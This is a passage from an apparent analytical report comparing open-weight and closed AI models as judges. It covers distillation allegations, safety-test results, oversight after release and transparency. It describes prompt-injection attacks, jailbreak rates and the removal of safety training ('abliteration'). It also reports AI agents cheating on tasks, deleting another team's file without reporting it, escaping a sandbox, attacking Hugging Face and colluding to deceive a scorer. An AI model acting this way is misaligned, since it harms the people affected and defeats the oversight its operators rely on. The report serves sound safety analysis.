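It can be unclear whether a model counts as "competing" with a provider's products. A chat model that a university gives away might compete with a paid assistant, while a company's private tool for sorting support requests probably doesn't. OpenAI's 2025 business terms allowed customers to train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customers didn't distribute those models. A reward model might qualify for this exception, but only if it isn't published.

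The licences of the main open judges are much looser:

| Judge | Licence | Conditions on training with its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | none |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Apache 2.0 | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | none, and DeepSeek expressly permits distillation |
| Kimi K2.5 | modified MIT | none, though very large commercial products that use the model must display its name |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen licence | documentation for a released model must credit Qwen |
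| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama community licence | the name of a released model must begin with "Llama" |

A model's licence can change between versions. Meta barred developers from using the outputs of Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models to improve other language models, then dropped the ban with Llama 3.1.

### The allegation that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, including over 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers against a rubric, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. It also allegedly sought reasoning data and answers to politically sensitive questions, worded to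 pass Chinese censorship.

Anthropic did not say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were for grading. Even if all of them were, 150,000 short verdicts would cost only $2,250 at the prices assumed above.

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through request metadata, but it did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. DeepSeek does not appear to have answered the grading allegation publicly. Moonshot denied that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). PC Gamer reported that when the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "pure slander".

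Many American commentators were unsympathetic too. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's moral position, but it is irrelevant to whether DeepSeek used false accounts.

Another objection is that distillation is normal practice. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, made this point to the state-run Global Times after Anthropic accused Alibaba as well. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote him calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate but objects to the fraud and the lack of permission. Both sides have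 an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic used its February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports and later accused SenseTime too.

### What companies and governments have done since

Anthropic later made much larger accusations. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators affiliated with Alibaba. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese companies and raises the Alibaba figure to over 151 million between May and July. Two of the cases involve judging. Zhipu (Z.ai) allegedly used Claude to judge its models' outputs and to score and filter training data, and Xiaomi allegedly used it to judge the quality of some answers.

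OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been sharing information for some months to detect such campaigns. In October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This is Anthropic's own figure and concerns Claude's reasoning, which a developer who wants only a verdict doesn't need, so the effect on unauthorised grading may be smaller.

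The US government has mostly issued warnings. In April, a White House memo described industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in a joint advisory (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government had earlier backed away from a plan to blacklist DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese companies, which Uren attributes to fear of escalating tensions with Beijing.

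Congress has considered the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify offenders and consider sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without opposition, but Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, 何 (2026) reported critics' objection that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so private contracts would partly determine whom the government punishes. The critics want to limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to add protections for open-source development and safety research.

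The term "distillation attack" still has no settled definition. A second bill, introduced in October, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes US technical standards, 180 days to start working with industry on one, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).

Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, The Straits Times reported.

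Under the strictest US measure so far, overseas data centres have needed a licence since 19 November to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. Guidance issued on 1 December gives some existing providers until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the requirement would mainly affect the large training runs that give a model its basic abilities. He expects measures against distillation to have an earlier effect, because they interfere with the later stages of training, which include training on preferences. In an early sign of this, Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person who spoke to Reuters.

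### Proprietary teachers behind open labelers

A developer who uses only open labelers may still depend on proprietary models indirectly, because the labelers may have been trained on those models' outputs. Some of this dependence is publicly documented, as with LLaVA and Skywork-Reward-V2. In a review published by The Straits Times, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese documents and found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. The researchers refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. The article doesn't establish whether Alibaba released those particular models.

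For newer Qwen models, the only evidence is Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If the allegation is true, it affects some of the best open judges. Qwen3.5 397B was among the leading open models at judging software agents, and Qwen3.6 27B labeled preference data for Apertus 1.5. Even if the Apertus developers avoided every proprietary service, they may still have trained on preferences that Claude indirectly influenced.

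That would not make the labels less accurate, and a developer could still run the judge and inspect its weights. But the success of Apertus 1.5 would be weaker evidence that open developers could manage if proprietary models had never existed. Tests for preference leakage would also become more complicated, since a Qwen judge might favour Claude's style for reasons nobody outside Alibaba could confirm.

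Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude within ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected requests from people using its models through coding tools. If this is true, developers who paid either company to run its open model may sometimes have received feedback from a proprietary model instead. Developers who run the downloaded weights themselves avoid this risk.

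### Data that cannot leave an organisation

Hospitals, banks and call centres often hold records that they are not allowed to send to an outside company. An open judge running on their own machines may be their only option. Dialpad, which sells business phone systems, tested how closely such a judge would match a proprietary one.

*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied voice agents that respond to a spoken request by calling software tools, for example to look up a booking. It used 313 examples from Confetti, a public dataset of customer conversations with known correct tool calls. Since companies rarely have correct answers for their own data, the researchers also had AI models judge the agents' tool calls without seeing the correct answers. The proprietary judges were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open ones were Qwen3 models of several sizes.

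Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with the proprietary judges about 80% of the time, and the 32B model agreed more than 85% of the time. An 8B model can run on a single graphics card, so it is a practical option for many organisations.

The figures measure agreement with other judges, not accuracy. Laskar and colleagues showed two experts 200 cases in which GPT-5 and Gemini disagreed, and the experts sided with Gemini in 52% and with GPT-5 in 48%. Neither model is therefore a clear standard for judging the other, and Qwen3 may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with the other judges.

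Some of the agreement may also be chance. If both judges accepted 70% of the tool calls, 80% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.52. An organisation should have its own staff check a few hundred verdicts before relying on the judge, especially since Confetti is public and the organisation's records may be quite different.

Users who access an open model through someone else's service give up the privacy advantage. Anthropic says the conversations that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. Many had reached the companies through routing services popular in the United States and Europe.

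### When a judge changes or disappears

A proprietary judge can be available for only about a year. OpenAI opened GPT-4V to developers as a preview in November 2023 and shut the preview down in December 2024, about half a year after Yu and colleagues first published RLAIF-V.

Anyone can still train on VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labeled, or have people check its pairs, but nobody can use the same version of the model to label new ones. This rules out the cleaner test of GPT-4V against RLAIF-V's open labelers, which Yu and colleagues did not run. A newer OpenAI model could be tested instead, but the result would be weak evidence about GPT-4V.

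Benchmarks have a similar problem when a provider retires the model they use as a judge. The replacement may grade more strictly or more leniently, so the scores it gives new models aren't comparable with older scores. The two judges that Zhou and colleagues compared differed by 4.3 points in their correctness scores. If one paper had used the first judge and a later paper the second, readers could have mistaken that difference for progress. Researchers can avoid this by publishing every response along with its score, so that others can grade the old and new responses with the same judge.

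Some services offer a general model name that always points to the latest version. A developer who labels data under that name for two months may end up with two sets of standards in one dataset, and the switch is harder to notice than a model's retirement. Dated versions are safer until the provider retires them.

A developer can also check whether the model has changed by resubmitting the same 500 pairs every week. Some verdicts will differ even if it hasn't, as they did in the tests by Sun and colleagues. If 8% usually differ, chance would rarely push the figure above about 10.5%, so 12% would be good reason to suspect a new version.

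With an open judge, a research group can keep a copy of the weights and record the prompt, settings and software. It should also record whether the weights were compressed, which some hosting services do to save memory, because compression can change close verdicts. With a proprietary judge, the group can record the version name and date, and keep every output in case the company withdraws the model.

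## How open and closed models score on safety tests

The labeler is only one influence on how a finished model behaves, so judging whether open models are less trustworthy more broadly requires safety tests of the models themselves. In a large public set of such tests from December 2026, open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones, most of all at resisting instructions planted by an attacker. But the two models that cheated most often were closed. The scores can't show how much of the gap comes from publishing the weights, because the open and closed models differ in many other ways.

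These results describe models as their developers released them, before anyone who downloaded the weights had retrained them.

### What the tests measure

Concerns about open models are mostly about misuse, manipulation and autonomy, and there are tests for each. For misuse, a tester makes harmful requests, either directly or through a jailbreak, and counts how often the model complies.

The usual test for manipulation is indirect prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction comes from a third party rather than the user. A user might ask an agent to summarise the day's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent fails if it follows that instruction.

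To test autonomy, testers give an agent an ordinary task and examine how it carries it out. One failure is reward hacking, or cheating, in which the agent passes the checks on its work without doing the work properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

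Scores for the first two kinds of test depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A model that fails against 2% of attacks looks safe on a single attempt, but an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 64% chance in 50. The same model could therefore score 2% on a test that allows one attempt and 26% on a test that allows 15.

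### Testing a model and testing a service

People rarely use a closed model on its own, because its owner can filter both requests and responses. Suppose a model complies with 10% of jailbreak attempts and a filter catches 80% of those responses. A tester using the service would measure a 2% failure rate. If the same model were open, a tester running the downloaded weights without the filter would measure 10%, even though the training was identical.

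Figures for closed models without their filters are scarce, and the few available are unflattering. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's newest model in a browser 31.5% of the time before its safeguards engaged. OpenAI, Google and Meta had published nothing comparable. Anthropic covered four kinds of agent use and OpenAI only one, while Google moved the subject to a separate document. The 31.5% doesn't show that Anthropic was behind, because a company that publishes its unprotected rate looks worse than one that doesn't.

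In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's public models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, each gave the other access with relaxed filters, so the results are closer to how the models behave without filters. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorism. All four are closed OpenAI models. Both companies warned that the tests were artificial and didn't reflect how their commercial products behave.

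Developers of open models can filter too, but only on their own services. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is stored in the weights. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that critics say such safeguards become harder to enforce after a release. A test of GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's service would therefore include the screening and monitoring, while a test of the downloaded model would not.

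Filters also fail. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) summarises findings from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. In some tests, layered protections broke down when attackers wrote prompts aimed at each filter in turn. The calculation above, in which the filter catches 80% of whatever the model lets through, assumes the attacker isn't trying to beat the filter.

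### Who runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker

The December 2026 results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan is an AI security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers. Many of its attacks come from public competitions, where people try to break models without knowing which ones they are. In one tally, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Only 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and about a quarter of the people made all the successful ones.

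Gray Swan (2026) says that it funds its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also runs private evaluations for AI developers and sells protection for deployed models. Poor scores for unprotected models are good advertising for that protection, but this is not evidence that the scores are wrong.

The company developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which also releases open-weight models. Those 12 cover cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, bias and how models interact with people. Nvidia did not help develop the tests of cheating, injected instructions, and chemical and biological misuse. The partnership does not appear to have favoured Nvidia's own model, which came last in two of the comparisons below.

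Developers who have paid for private evaluations may have trained their models against similar attacks. That would make the models safer against those attacks, but their scores would overstate how well they resist others. The benchmark items are private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

The tracker's headline scores also do not separate refusals by the model from blocks by a filter. They measure how often "safeguards" break, and a closed model's safeguards may include both.

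### Cheating on tasks

The cheating test puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats. Twenty models have scores, and these are some of them:

| Model | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 14.1% |
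| Gemini 4 models | closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than any open-weight model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

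Small differences in this table mean little. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The best open model scored clearly worse than that model, but its 16.6% can't be reliably distinguished from Claude Opus 5's 14.1%, and some Gemini 4 models did no better than the best open model.

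Scores vary more among closed models than between open and closed models. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a spread of about 55 points, while the worst open model is 43 points behind the best closed one.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers separate tests of the model's hacking ability by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems for security risks. GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in some of the tests. This is a safety problem, and it also makes the model's ability harder to measure, because a correct answer may not show that the model could solve the task.

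Closed models have also cheated outside the tracker's scenarios, with worse consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI's later models now have the lowest cheating rates in the tracker. They may have improved, but 25 scenarios are too few to rule out rare behaviour of this kind.

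This test is also relevant to the choice of judge, because a lenient judge rewards false claims of success, and the open judges in OSReward were more lenient than Claude Opus 4.8. Faisal also reports Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A developer with a lenient judge might therefore end up with a less trustworthy agent. The cheating scores are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because they don't show which judges each developer used. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash show that developers with access to strong proprietary models can still produce models that cheat.

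### Injected instructions

On injected instructions, the gap between open and closed models is much wider. The published figures give the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. The last column converts this into a rate for a single attack, using the formula above:

| Model | Weights | Compromised within 15 attacks | Implied rate per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 2.3% | 0.16% |
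| Gemini 4 Carbon | closed | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | open | 94.3% | 17.4% |

The figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The conversion to single-attack rates is rough because real attacks aren't independent, but it shows that the 15-attack figures, if anything, understate the gap. Nvidia's Nemotron is about 40 times as likely as Gemini 4 Argon to be compromised within 15 attacks, but more than 100 times as likely to be compromised by any single attack.

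Google's models did best on injected instructions, with Anthropic's close behind, but they trailed both OpenAI's and Anthropic's on cheating. A single ranking of models by trustworthiness would hide how the order changes with the test.

A score like Nemotron's disqualifies a model from running an agent that reads email or web pages, unless something else protects the agent. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that people who host an open-weight model themselves need "reasonable alignment built in", because they have no provider to add protection. He also warned that attackers have started to use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions.

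Open models differ in how well they resist attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and found it potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. In December 2025, Help Net Security cited the International AI Safety Report as finding that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about 50% of the time. That implies a success rate of 6.7% per attempt, the same as for attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro a year later. The tests differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the best closed models have greatly reduced a weakness that was common until recently, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro has not.

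### Harmful requests

For chemical and biological weapons, the tracker gives the chance that a single jailbreak attack gets through, and it covers 54 models. These are the newest closed ones:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even these safeguards can fail under repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, and iAfrica reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. The owner of a closed service can notice someone making that many attempts and close the account, but the developer of a downloaded model has no way to detect or stop them.

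A competition in November 2026 compared open and closed models more directly. Of the 24 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was again the easiest, at 11.4%. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be 4% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 84% for Nemotron.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models it was compared with. Refusing more isn't always better, though, because some sensitive questions come from students and doctors. Suppose one model refuses 95% of dangerous questions and 40% of legitimate ones, and another refuses 85% and 5%. The first blocks more questions, but a hospital might reasonably prefer the second. A test that counts blocked questions should also count the harmless ones a model refuses.

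The 2025 cross-tests showed a similar trade-off between answering more questions and answering accurately. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were uncertain, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and hallucinated more.

### Why the gap does not show that openness is the cause

The same gap could arise even if publishing weights doesn't make models less safe. In an invented example, careful developers' models cheat in 5% of runs and careless developers' models in 45%, whether or not the weights are public. Ten of 16 closed models come from careful developers, but only one of four open models does. The closed models then average 20% and the open ones 35%, a 15-point gap due entirely to who made the models.

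Developers' work to prevent cheating, rather than closed weights, may explain the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their leading models closed, and both evidently put a lot of work into preventing cheating. xAI also keeps Grok closed, but Grok 4.7 did worse than all four open models. If closed weights were the cause, Grok should have benefited too.

Differences in age and size also complicate the comparison. According to the International AI Safety Report, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading proprietary ones, but safety scores can change a lot in a few months. Anthropic's rate on the cheating test, for example, fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. An open model might score worse because its developer is a generation behind on safety work in general. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line, so its poor result may be partly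 due to its size.

The developer's country could also explain some of the difference in scores, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the US models that CAISI compares them with come from companies under different laws and pressures. It can't explain all of it, because Nvidia is American and its open model did worst on injected instructions and in the November competition.

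The sample is also very small. Only four open-weight models have cheating scores, and models from the same developer tend to share data and methods, so they aren't fully independent evidence. The injection figures for two open models are striking, but two models are too few to show a general pattern.

Openness probably still affects the test scores, because a developer who can't filter requests after release has one less layer of protection. When a competition uncovers a new attack, the owner of a closed service can block it for every user within days, but copies of an open model that people have already downloaded don't change. Some developers may also put less effort into refusals because they expect others to remove them. The scores don't show how large this effect is, and any estimate I gave would be a guess about motives.

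Testers could make better comparisons by running the same open model twice, once from the downloaded weights and once through its developer's filtered service. The difference in scores would measure the effect of the filters alone. GLM-5.3 would suit this test, since Z.ai offers both. Testers could also compare open and closed models of similar size and age from the same company.

On 2 December, Gray Swan added injection results to the tracker for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which apparently uses Gray Swan's own protection. If that version resists most attacks, the 94.3% reflects missing protection more than public weights.

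### Fully open models and the source of feedback

Results for Nemotron, Kimi and GLM are weak evidence about fully open models such as Olmo 3 and Apertus. The fully open models are mostly smaller, and the research institutes and universities that make them use different data and have different aims.

Blank, Ying and colleagues found that preference training made Olmo 3 7B more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure, which is the clearest safety-related result for a fully open model so far. Because the training data were public, the researchers could trace the change to particular preference pairs and show that reversing them prevented it. With a closed model, outsiders could have measured the problem but not found its source, so the result supports the way Olmo's developers published the model, even though it counts against the model itself.

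The same study doesn't show whether open or proprietary feedback makes models safer, because the pairs that GPT-4.1 labeled also had different responses from the other pairs.

The work on Tülu 3 by Geng, Ivison and colleagues has the same limitation. Two of the three datasets without GPT-4o's labels preserved more of the model's resistance to jailbreaks than the data with them, so the labels gave no obvious protection.

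A developer could isolate the labeler's effect by having an open judge and a proprietary judge label the same responses, training the same starting model on each set of labels, and giving both models the same tests of refusal, injected instructions and cheating. The prompts would have to include harmful requests and agent tasks, which Silkie's prompts mostly lacked.

The choice of judge may make only a small difference to refusals, because both open judges used for Apertus 1.5 did well on the safety items in RewardBench 2. A proprietary judge seems more likely to help reduce cheating, because the best ones lead at spotting false claims of success.

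## Oversight and inspection after a model is released

The owner of a closed model can ban users, change its filters or withdraw it at any time. A developer who publishes weights has none of these powers over a downloaded copy, and anyone with a copy can remove its safety training. Outsiders can study open weights more freely, but they usually also need the training data and labels to find out why a model behaves badly, and most open-weight developers keep those private.

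### Who controls a model in use

An open model can run on its developer's servers, on another company's or on the user's own, and this determines who can supervise it:

| Power | Closed model | Open model on a hosted service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what users ask | owner | host | user only |
| Ban a user | owner | host | nobody |
| Change the filters | owner, for every user | host, for its own customers | user only |
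| Withdraw the model | owner, for every user | host, for its own customers | nobody |
| Retrain the model | owner | anyone with the weights | anyone with the weights |

Through monitoring, Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company would have seen their requests.

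These powers have limits. A provider can ban an account, but the person can open another. Anthropic's distillation complaint of February 2026 involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Monitoring fails if someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. It also requires that the provider be able to read its customers' conversations, so some hospitals and banks can't use such a service.

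Xu and colleagues distribute the Apertus weights through a gated download, which records that the user accepts an acceptable-use policy and lets the developers send out updates, such as corrections to faults. This helps users who cooperate, but the developers can't make anyone install an update, and a user can pass the weights on to people who never saw the policy.

### Copies without safety training

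Safety training changes a model's weights so that it refuses certain requests, but someone with the weights can change them again. Altering a model so that it stops refusing is commonly called "abliteration". In a 2025 opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that removing safeguards takes little expertise or money. They counted hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss within months of its release in August 2025.

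CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He may be exaggerating about obscure models, but it is a reasonable assumption about any well-known one.

The 8,000 figure counts uploads, and one altered model can be uploaded several times in different sizes or file formats. It also doesn't show how many people use these models or why. Some use them for security research or to avoid needless refusals. Hugging Face hosts about two million models, so roughly 0.4% are altered. That share hardly matters for misuse, because a person needs only one altered model.

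Anthropic's September 2026 test of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 suggests that the risk of making a model useless isn't a dependable protection against people altering it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that after the testers changed the weights, the model's refusals were weaker but it could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent repetition would be welcome, but the result fits what researchers have found with older models.

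### What developers publish

Even a developer that can't control its model after release can help others to inspect it. The usual practices differ widely:

| | Olmo 3 | Apertus 1.5 | Typical open-weight release | Closed laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes, with intermediate versions | yes, with intermediate versions | final version | no |
| Preference data | yes | yes, with the wider pool of scored responses | no | no |
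| Labeler | named: model size and GPT-4.1 | named: two Qwen models, with their instructions | vague or not stated | vague or not stated |
| Reward model | none needed for DPO | none needed for DPO | rarely | no |
| Training code | yes | yes | rarely | no |
| Safety tests | benchmark results | benchmark results and manual tests before release | from detailed to almost nothing | often long reports, which outsiders can only partly repeat |

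The last two columns are generalisations, and individual developers may do better or worse. But the third column is a fair description of the best-known open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), Stanford's annual AI Index survey also found that developers released most of the models it tracked without their training code.

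The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, measures disclosure more systematically. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either disclosed adequately or didn't. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. The averages for all open and all closed developers below follow from the published group averages:

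| Developers | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM and AI21 Labs (open) | 81 |
| DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba (open) | 30 |
| All five open developers | about 50 |
| All eight closed developers | about 35 |

Open developers disclosed more on average, but mostly because of IBM's record score of 95. Without IBM, their average would be about 39. The four largest closed developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged about 40, well above DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. So a person who chose a popular open-weight model over a popular closed one would have had access to the weights but, on average, less information about how the company made the model.

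IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all scored well, though Writer is a closed developer. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for more documentation. This could explain the high scores better than openness does.

The average transparency score for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the standard for several indicators. The index team also had to gather the information itself for six companies that submitted no report, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The scores are for models such as Claude 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which their developers have since replaced. The index did not cover the organisations behind Olmo and Apertus.

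According to Wan and colleagues, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. This makes the safety results in every column of the table less reliable, because a model may do well on questions that were in its training data.

Outsiders can still review a closed laboratory's reasoning. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR examined Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to create new chemical or biological weapons. MCNAIR found that the conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which people judged the model's advice, rather than on automated tests. Readers can ask whether those exercises were demanding enough, but they would need Anthropic's help to repeat them.

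Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but testing normally starts after the release. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights. If CAISI had found an unacceptable danger, Z.ai could not have recalled the model. A closed laboratory can give testers access before release and can still act on their results afterwards, though Wan and colleagues found that only some companies allow outside tests before release.

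### Tracing a bad preference

Suppose users notice that a vision-language model often misreads clocks. Its developer has published 100,000 preference pairs, of which 2,000 involve clocks. A researcher checks 200 of these by hand and finds that the labeler preferred the wrong time in 150, while 10 of 200 other pairs have wrong labels. The researcher corrects or removes the clock pairs and repeats the preference training. If the new model reads clocks properly, the labels were the cause.

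The test requires the pairs, the model from just before preference training, and the code and settings, but not the resources to rebuild the whole model. The DPO training of RLAIF-V's 7B model took Yu and colleagues only six hours on eight chips.

With only the final weights, a researcher could show that the model misreads clocks and might fix the problem by training it on correct examples. But the weights don't record whether the mistake came from captions in the original training data, the example answers used later, or the preference data. If the labeler had also misread thermometers and pressure gauges, those errors would remain until somebody noticed them separately.

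Published intermediate versions provide some of the missing information. DPO's implied score, used earlier to rank responses, also shows what a stage of training taught the model about any pair. For responses $y_a$ and $y_b$ to the same prompt $x$, the change in preference is

$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_a \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_b \mid x)} \right].$$

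If $m$ is positive, preference training moved the model towards $y_a$. Suppose $y_a$ is the correct time and $y_b$ is the wrong one. If preference training halved the probability of $y_a$ and doubled that of $y_b$, then with $\beta = 0.1$, $m$ is $0.1 \times (-0.693 - 0.693) \approx -0.139$, so this stage made the fault worse. Anyone could run this check on Apertus 1.5 8B, because Xu and colleagues released separate versions from before and after DPO. The check identifies the stage but not which preference pairs were responsible, and it works only for faults that somebody thinks to test.

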